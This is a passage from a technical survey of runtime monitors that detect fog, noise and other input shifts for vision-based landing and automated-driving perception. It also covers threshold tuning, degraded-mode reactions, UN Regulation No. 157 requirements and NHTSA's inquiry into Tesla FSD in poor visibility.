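| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Extra brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
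| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Noise, mildest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor caught nearly all the errors in heavy fog, but only because it rejected about 95% of the images, including most of the 71% that the network got right. It also rejected nearly every image with even the mildest noise. Dario and colleagues find such rejection rates acceptable because these conditions are rare, but an airport with frequent fog would lose the function almost completely on foggy days.

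The four properties do not fully account for frosted blur. At medium severity, the network was wrong on nearly twice as many images as it was without the blur, but the monitor's rejection rate was 19% in both cases.

The OMS monitor did worst under strong noise, where it rejected 6% of the wrong outputs and 46% of the right ones. This is probably because it checks the features of detected runways, and there may be nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting a runway.

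The fog results also show that an ODD can contain a limit that no monitor checks directly. The stated ODD excludes fog, so every foggy image violates it. But LARD contains no weather data, and the ODD monitor checks only the landing cone. Adding fog to an image doesn't change the aircraft's position or attitude, so this monitor can't detect fog of any density. Only the OOD monitor can, and it accepted 60% of the images in light fog. A real aircraft would need a visibility sensor or a weather report to enforce the limit.

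The 66.6% reduction in availability in heavy fog is a loss only if the developer meant the system to work in fog. If fog is outside the ODD, the system should reject a foggy image even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### EASA's guidance and the network's internal features

The runway study draws on machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA defines an ODD for the learned component itself, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. It also recommends that training data represent that ODD and stresses the need to monitor for OOD inputs.

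*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same guidance and reports that it names three things to monitor: the model's input, its output and its internal *situation representation*. The paper takes a neural network's situation representation to be the features that connect input and output. It argues that engineers can already monitor inputs and outputs but lack a way to monitor these features.

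The researchers' network locates the four corners of a runway. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns among them. They found 512 patterns, which they call atoms, and can approximate any patch's description well by adding eight atoms together.

They then sorted the atoms into content and style. The images came from a flight simulator and three kinds of aerial imagery, which show the same kind of scene with different colours and textures. They classed an atom as content if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. The content atoms they inspected responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. Content atoms carried about 82% of the network's weight in locating the corners.

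The monitor checks which atoms on its list are active in an image. It rejects the image by default, and each active atom can only raise the probability of acceptance. With 34 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 in separating images that show a runway from crops of the same images with all four runway corners out of view.

This is good evidence that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but weak evidence of how it handles weather, because the test included no fog, rain or darkness as such. In partial fog, some runway features may remain visible while others disappear, and nobody has measured how the monitor's score then relates to the error in locating the corners. Valentin and colleagues also point out that if all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would count as content. A monitor that lists this atom might reject an image of a plainly visible runway under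 cloud.

The two landing studies use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently, which matters when comparing them with EASA's guidance. Dario and colleagues apply it to any input for which the network's output is wrong, while Valentin and colleagues apply it to inputs that lack the features the network relies on. A network can misplace a corner even when all those features are present, so an input can be out-of-model-scope under the first definition but not the second.

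### One density model for weather and unknown objects

Four simple image properties aren't enough to detect a new object, and an OMS monitor needs access to the perception network, which a supplier may keep secret. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using a second, general-purpose network called a *vision foundation model*. This network is trained on a very large and varied collection of images, so its features cover much more than one driving dataset.

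The monitor passes the perception system's training images through the foundation model and fits a probability density to the resulting features, so it needs no examples of fog or unknown objects. At run time, it calculates the density for each new image and flags the image if the density is low.

The study compared four foundation models and five ways of modelling their features. In most tests, the ordinary images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mainly from German cities. The best monitor combined a normalizing flow with a version of Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions. The table shows how many changed images this monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

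| Change | Changed images accepted |
|---|---|
| Real hazards lying on the road | 16% |
| Objects added by an image generator | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The monitor detected both kinds of shift with one score, but it often missed light fog and real rain. It detected artificial rain almost perfectly, probably because the artificial images show drops on the lens, while the real ones show only rain in the scene. Traces of the image generator may have helped it detect the generated objects.

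Detectors that used a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes performed less consistently across the types of change. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 0.98 in dense fog but 0.45 on the generated objects, slightly worse than guessing. Broad training made the most difference in detecting objects. The foundation model accepted 2% of the images with generated objects, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet accepted 53%.

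Keser and colleagues tested whether low density is associated with errors by taking segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and running them on street scenes from India. One network's *mean intersection over union*, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter with the highest density.

So the score carries some information about errors, but the gain came from discarding three quarters of the images. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of the Cityscapes images, was stricter still, and the monitor rejected almost every Indian image. A car with this setting would be unavailable in India, even if its network worked well there.

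### Whether the monitor has to identify the change

A single density score does not show whether an image is unusual because of fog, a failing camera or a kangaroo. The score is still enough if the system has only one response. For example, an aircraft that breaks off its landing whenever an image is rejected can do so without identifying the cause.

A car can usually respond to a change in more than one way, and the right response depends on the cause. Ferreira and colleagues divide covariate shift into sensor failures and changes in external conditions. A system can deal with some sensor failures by adjusting the sensor's settings or switching to a backup. Switching to a second camera does not help much in fog, because the fog obscures the view of both cameras.

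A single score also becomes uninformative once one cause has triggered a flag. If fog has already pushed the density below the threshold, the score won't trigger a new flag when a kangaroo steps into the road.

Combining monitors can help diagnose the cause of an alarm. If a visibility sensor reads 100 m and the density is low, fog is the likely cause. If visibility is good and the density has been low for an hour, the lens may be dirty. If the density drops suddenly in clear air, something unfamiliar may have entered the scene. Valentin and colleagues' monitor can also report which expected runway features are missing. Developers need this information even when the system doesn't, because they can't tell from an unexplained alarm whether to collect foggy images, add a class or replace a camera.

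### Tests for harmful shift over time

The monitors above judge one image at a time. Another approach is to follow the error rate over many images and raise an alarm only if it has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that ignores a change in the images as long as the model still performs well. It has four steps:

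1. The developer chooses a measure of loss, such as the share of wrong outputs, and a tolerated increase, such as 5 percentage points.
2. The developer measures the loss on labelled images from the original conditions and calculates an upper limit for the true value.
3. During use, the system receives the correct labels for new images, possibly after a delay, and updates a lower limit for the current loss.
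4. The test raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 2 plus the tolerated increase.

In an invented example, a network is wrong on 4% of clear images, with an upper limit of 6% on its error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm level is 11%. If the network is wrong on 20% of images from the start of use, the lower limit on its error rate might be 8% after 100 labelled images and 11.5% after 200, when the test raises the alarm. The test needs time because the lower limit starts far below the true error rate and approaches it only as labelled images accumulate.

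Repeated checking makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. If a developer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits over time that all hold at once with a stated probability. If performance never falls by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test *ever* raises an alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, as long as the images are independent.

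They tried the test on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of artificial fog. For each image, the model gave a set of possible labels built to include the correct one at least 90% of the time, and they tolerated a 5-point drop in that rate. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. By contrast, the OOD monitor rejected 40% of the runway images in light fog, although the network's error rate had risen by only 4 points.

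The delay can be much longer when the shift comes late. If conditions vary, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error makes a recent rise slow to show. Suppose the network from the example has processed 10,000 clear images, with 4% wrong, before fog raises its error rate to 20%. The average reaches the alarm level of 11% only after about 7,800 foggy images.

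Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test does. This shortens the memory but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the guaranteed average time between false alarms is only 20 images. Raising that average to 10,000 images means lowering each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.01%, which again requires more evidence and time.

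#### Tests without labels

A car rarely learns the correct label for what it has just passed, so its true errors are usually unknown. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace them with estimates. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Using labelled data, they choose a cut-off above which an estimate usually means a large error. In use, the test counts the inputs whose estimates exceed that cut-off.

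The reasoning rests on a simple inequality:

share of inputs with a large error ≥ share above the cut-off − share above the cut-off with a small error

Measuring the last term requires labels, so the test uses its value from the labelled data. Suppose 10% of the labelled inputs exceeded the cut-off, and 2% of the labelled inputs exceeded it despite having a small error. If 25% of inputs exceed it in use, the test gives a lower bound of 23% (25% minus 2%) on the share with a large error.

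This inference fails if the shift makes the second model wrong. Fog might lead it to predict large errors on many images that the network handles well. If 17% of all inputs now had a predicted error above the cut-off but a small actual error, as few as 8% might have a large actual error, the same as before, and the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues assume that the share of inputs above the cut-off with a small actual error does not grow, and report that their experiments violated this assumption only slightly. Those experiments mainly used tables such as house prices and census records, so they are weak evidence about fog.

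In their experiment with census data, models predicted people's incomes in states and years outside their training data. The shift began at observation 3,300, and the alarm came an average of 427 observations later. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 1% of them.

The test needs independent scenes. If a car meets one only every ten seconds, a delay of 427 scenes lasts 71 minutes, compared with 43 seconds if every frame from a camera at ten frames a second counted. Other methods also need no labels. *A learning based hypothesis test for harmful covariate shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement between models, which Amoukou and colleagues class as a heuristic with no general guarantee.

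Such tests are too slow to protect a pedestrian in a sudden fog bank. They suit slow changes, such as a lens gathering scratches, because a day's delay hardly matters and people have time to label a sample of recordings. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also compares current performance with the original measurement, which a monitor for slow drift must do.

### Setting the threshold

The hazard analysis gives an ODD monitor its threshold, such as the visibility below which the car can no longer stop in time. OOD and OMS scores have no such threshold, so the developer has to choose one from data. But the monitor has to work on changes that the data may not include.

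Dang and colleagues studied this with 24 monitors, each a combination of dataset, network and scoring method, and nine threats of the kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used: new classes, changes of appearance and adversarial attacks. They set each threshold on four different collections of images and then tested it on ordinary images and one threat:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
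- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when developers tuned them on ordinary images and examples of the expected threat. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and these examples outweighed those of the expected threat so heavily that including the latter made no measurable difference. When the threat was unknown, ordinary images alone worked better than a mixture of other threats. A developer who expects fog should therefore tune the threshold on ordinary and foggy images, and should not assume that a mixture of blur, noise and unknown objects prepares the monitor for everything else.

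The result also casts doubt on published scores. A high AUROC doesn't show that anyone could find a good threshold before meeting the threat.

The metric the developer optimizes also matters. Dang and colleagues began with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 runs, the best threshold by this measure rejected every test image. Suppose, for example, that the network is wrong on 80 of 100 tuning images. Rejecting all of them gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.89. A monitor that catches 60 of the errors and rejects only two of the 20 correct outputs scores 0.85, so choosing by F1 score would select the useless monitor that rejects everything.

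The *geometric mean* of recall and specificity avoids this. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. If the monitor rejects everything, its specificity is zero, so its geometric mean is also zero, compared with 0.82 for the other monitor. Dang and colleagues found that tuning with this measure keeps more correct outputs, while tuning with the F1 score on a balanced set catches more errors. Both gave a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs, which fixes the loss of availability but doesn't control how many errors the monitor misses.

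A developer can recognize a bad threshold by several signs:

- *The monitor rejects nearly everything or nearly nothing in some condition.* On the runway images, the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of those with the mildest noise. Its alarms then carry no information about which outputs are wrong.
- *Rejected outputs are wrong no more often than the rest.* The figures of 21% and 22% for the OOD and ODD monitors, against an overall error rate of 20%, are an example. This can also mean that the score itself is unsuitable, in which case no threshold will help.
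- *The monitor rejects far more ordinary images than planned.* If the runway monitor's limits cut off 1% at each end of four properties, they should reject at most 8% of images like the training ones. It rejected 19% of the unaltered test images. The limits came from only 22 runways, which may not have shown enough of the normal variation, and some of the test images were outside the landing cone.
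- *The threshold moves a long way when the tuning images change.* If adding one kind of blur shifts it substantially, the developer has little reason to trust it under a change that nobody has tested.

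## Choosing the safety reaction

An alarm protects people only if the car responds to it. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write an *update strategy* before deployment. It defines what to do immediately after a monitor's alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

The table lists the possible reactions from mildest to strongest for a car at 90 km/h. The times for handing over and stopping come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems. The other times are rough estimates.

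| Reaction | Changes it suits | Time needed | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the input | Slight changes that the network still handles; early lens wear | None on the road, but days or weeks until an engineer acts | The car carries on unprotected |
| Clean or recalibrate the sensor | Mud, raindrops, some glare, a slightly misaligned camera | Under a second for exposure, seconds for washing | The camera may be blind during the wash, and a wrong correction distorts every later image |
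| Rely more on other sensors | Glare or dirt that affects one kind of sensor | Well under a second | The car loses its backup |
| Slow down | Fog, rain or darkness that shortens the detection distance | About 3 s from 90 to 70 km/h | A following car may run into it |
| Refuse to engage | Bad weather at the start of a trip; a worn sensor | None | A person has to drive in the same conditions |
| Hand over to a driver | Fog or rain that thickens gradually | 10 s or more | The driver may be distracted, or see no better than the camera |
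| Reach a minimal risk condition | A loss of view that leaves no safe way to continue | About 6 s of braking, usually after a failed handover | Other traffic may hit the stopped car |
| Suspend the fleet | Weather across a whole area; a weakness that all the cars share | Minutes to hours | Stranded passengers and lost service |

### Reactions that keep the car moving

Logging is enough for a change that tests have shown to be harmless, such as the green tint of a replacement camera. The log has to record the conditions as well as the event. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to store the date, time and reason for each request for the driver to take over, but one permitted reason is "unplanned event", which includes bad weather, road works and approaching emergency vehicles. An engineer who wants to find every handover in fog needs a more detailed record.

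Cleaning works only on conditions that the car can clear. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety agency NHTSA to Tesla, separates these from conditions that a vehicle cannot clear. Wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with some light sources, but none of these removes a fog bank. Washing the lens also covers the camera with water, and a car at 90 km/h travels 25 m for every second that this lasts.

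Relying on radar is a suitable reaction to glare, but the camera then can't compensate for any weakness in the radar, so the developer has to check what the radar misses. The car should probably slow down as well.

Slowing down shortens the car's stopping distance, so it is the natural first response to fog. The main danger is being hit from behind, because a driver following closely in fog has little time to notice the change. Braking early and gently helps. At 2 m/s², the car takes 2.8 seconds to slow from 90 to 70 km/h and covers about 62 m.

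Preventing the system from engaging avoids a handover on the move, because the person is already driving. This works well for fog at the start of a trip or a scratched lens that needs a workshop, but it doesn't help if the car meets fog mid-journey, when the system is already driving.

### Handing over and stopping

A handover to the driver is too slow for many changes. If low sun blinds the camera for three seconds, the glare will often end before a distracted driver takes control. A handover suits fog that thickens over minutes, provided the driver can see further than the system can.

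If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. For example, the car might stop in a live lane where fog limits visibility to 100 m. A human driver who approaches at 90 km/h on a wet road, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 116 m to stop, and would hit the car at about 40 km/h. If the automated car had continued at 50 km/h, the same driver would have matched its speed after closing only about 32 m of the gap.

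Stopping in a live lane is a poor response to fog if the car can still drive safely at a lower speed, but it makes sense if the car has lost its view altogether. Hazard lights reduce the risk of a collision, and stopping on a hard shoulder instead reduces it much more.

A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, so its operator needs another way to avoid stopping it in the road. Fog affects many cars at once, and if 200 taxis each react correctly by stopping, a city may have 200 obstacles when visibility is worst. An operator that acts on a forecast can stop accepting trips half an hour before the fog arrives and let most cars finish their journeys. Suspending service only in the foggy districts preserves more of it, but the operator must then route cars around those districts. Suspending the whole fleet makes sense when every car has the same weakness, such as after a software update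 that makes them all worse at seeing in glare.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without continuous input from the driver. Drivers may use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original rules came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

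The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system reliably recognises a target. The minimum is 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h, 75 m for 90 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. From 70 km/h upwards, the minimum is close to the stopping distance for a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s². The car in the earlier stopping-distance example braked slightly harder and needed 65 m to stop from 90 km/h.

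On the road, the system has to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. If fog reduces the range to 50 m, the regulation's table gives a maximum speed of 70 km/h. At 30 m, the same reaction time and braking rate give 54 km/h.

The regulation also requires strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the range. Its examples are preventing activation, returning control to the driver and slowing down when visibility is too low. The manufacturer describes its strategies, which are assessed during approval.

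The system must continuously check for failures and confirm its detection range, for example by verifying that it has detected at least one object at the declared distance since the car started. A camera blocked by mud would fail that check. The manufacturer must also show that wear will not reduce performance below the minimum during the system's lifetime. The lens in the earlier example started with a range of 120 m and lost half a metre a week, so its range would fall below the 75 m required for 90 km/h after 90 weeks.

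When the system detects bad weather that it can't handle, the sequence is as follows:

1. It immediately issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.
2. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the demand and adds a vibration if the car is still moving.
3. If the driver has not responded, it starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre* no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request. The hazard lights come on, and the car aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
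4. The car stops and the system switches off. The driver can't reactivate it until the next engine start.

At a constant 90 km/h, the car travels 250 m during those 10 seconds and another 78 m while braking. If it reliably detects obstacles only 50 m ahead, it cannot stop in time for them at any point during the handover. The system therefore has to slow the car while it waits for the driver, and the regulation allows this. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately. A single failed sensor counts as a severe failure only if something else also affects safe operation, which could include thick fog.

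The regulation lets a system operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that the car has a chance of leaving the traffic. Fog can make the lane change impossible. If the system detects no vehicle behind in the next lane, it must assume one is approaching just beyond its rearward range, at up to 160 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h. It should aim not to make that vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². A car travelling at 70 km/h needs at least 84 m of clear view behind to do this, and in fog it may have only 50 m.

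Moving onto the hard shoulder is easier because the regulation assumes slower traffic there, so the same car would need less than 15 m. A car in the lane beside the shoulder can therefore often pull onto it in fog, while a car in the middle lane may have to stop where it is.

### The global rules adopted in 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general: a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the markets that endorsed the regulation. It gives the rules' expected entry into force as about a month later. The forum also amended around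 ninety existing regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without traditional controls.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a register of vehicle rules, the proposed global regulation requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after deployment. The manufacturer must also document a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. For a car that may meet fog, a convincing safety case would have to explain how the car recognises that it is leaving its ODD and why its reaction is safe. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also records late changes to Regulation No. 185 that amended the requirements for *fallback*, which is what happens when a system can't continue driving.

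In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates. The driver remains responsible throughout, so Regulation No. 157 doesn't cover it. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, allows for the possibility that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. Under the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the driver is expected to be in control at all times.

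That arrangement works only if the driver notices when the system needs help. A driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well while glare blinds the cameras, and so have no reason to suspect a problem.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility after four crash reports. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency closed that preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026. By then it had counted nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis was also to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026)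 still described the case as an engineering analysis. NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect" and has not concluded in these documents that one exists.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

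The evidence suggests that the flag came too late or not at all. It does not show how often the software fails, because NHTSA selected crashes rather than sampling all drives in poor visibility. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the camera's loss of performance in glare. NHTSA is also examining the updated system and is concerned about late or missing warnings in both versions.

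NHTSA followed up with the letter of 2 July 2026, which required a response by 12 August. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and then for the times to the alert and to disengagement. These intervals add up. If the system needs 2 seconds to recognise a dust cloud and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver takes another 3 seconds to brake, a car at 90 km/h travels 137 m before the brakes come on. The warning would then come too late to prevent a collision with a vehicle stopped inside the cloud 100 m ahead.

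The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Regulation No. 157 requires a sound or vibration with every transition demand. The two kinds of system have different duties, but a silent yellow symbol is unlikely to alert a driver who isn't looking at the display.

NHTSA also questions Tesla about its public claims, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's website states that drivers must actively supervise the system. These claims are hard to reconcile in fog, because a driver who believes the system can handle a whiteout has less reason to prepare to intervene. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited the system or that they were responsible for intervening.

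### How long to wait before reacting

Lowering the alarm threshold could make warnings earlier, but it would also produce more false alarms. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA also asks about this trade-off, requesting details of every change meant to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and of any effect on missed detections.

Even a low error rate per frame can produce too many alarms. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Logging them would do no harm, but drivers would not tolerate 36 requests an hour to take over, and a car that stopped that often would be dangerous.

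The usual remedy is to wait until the monitor has flagged several frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of five consecutive false flags would be 0.001⁵, and the car would have one false alarm in about three million years of continuous driving.

But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes one false flag will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The table keeps the overall rate of false flags at 0.1% and varies how strongly they cluster.

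| Chance that a false flag follows another | Separate bursts per hour | Bursts of at least five frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 36 | Practically none |
| 50% | 18 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.4 |

At 80%, waiting for five frames removes about 60% of the bursts and leaves nearly three false alarms an hour. At 90%, it removes only a third. A developer has to measure the clustering on real drives, because multiplying single-frame error rates greatly underestimates the number of false alarms.

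Waiting for five frames also delays the reaction by half a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 m. If the car must brake for a flagged object ahead, that distance is added to the 65 m it needs to stop. The delay matters less if fog thickens gradually and the car only reacts by slowing down.

The wait can be even longer if the monitor sometimes misses real fog. If it flags 90% of foggy frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it flags all of the first five is only 59%. Requiring any five of the last seven frames instead raises the chance of a timely alarm to 97%, but the alarm can take up to 0.2 seconds longer and there will be some extra false alarms.

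The developer can set a different wait for each reaction. The car can log the first flagged frame, ease off the accelerator after three and request a handover only after twenty. With 80% clustering, false flags would make it ease off four to five times an hour but request a handover only about once in ten hours. Twenty frames take two seconds, and the car is already slowing down for most of that time.

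### Separate limits for entering and leaving the degraded mode

Fog is patchy, and visibility estimates fluctuate. Suppose a car slows down when visibility falls below 185 m, the earlier example's limit for driving at 90 km/h with a margin, and its successive readings are 200, 183, 188, 182, 190, 184, 205 and 225 m. If it uses the same limit to speed up again, it changes mode six times, braking and accelerating while the drivers behind can barely see it.

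Engineers can prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using one limit to enter a mode and another to leave it. If the car enters the slower mode below 185 m and leaves it only above 220 m, the same readings cause two changes. They can also require visibility to stay above 220 m for a minute, so that a short gap in the fog doesn't send the car back to full speed.

The whole gap should lie on the clear side of the safety limit. If the developer centred it on 185 m, with limits of 170 and 200 m, a car arriving from clear air would still drive at 90 km/h in visibility of 175 m, where it has lost part of its margin. The gap must also be wider than the usual fluctuation in the readings. If the estimate varies by 10 m either way, a 15 m gap will not stop the switching.

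A wide gap reduces availability. In steady visibility of 200 m, a car that came from thicker fog stays in the slower mode, while an identical car that came from clear air continues at 90 km/h. The faster car may then catch up with the slower one, so the developer should keep the speed difference small enough for the faster car to brake comfortably.

A stronger reaction should be harder to reverse. A car that slowed down for fog can return to its normal speed automatically once the fog has cleared. After a handover, the driver should decide whether to reactivate the system, because repeated transfers of control would be confusing.
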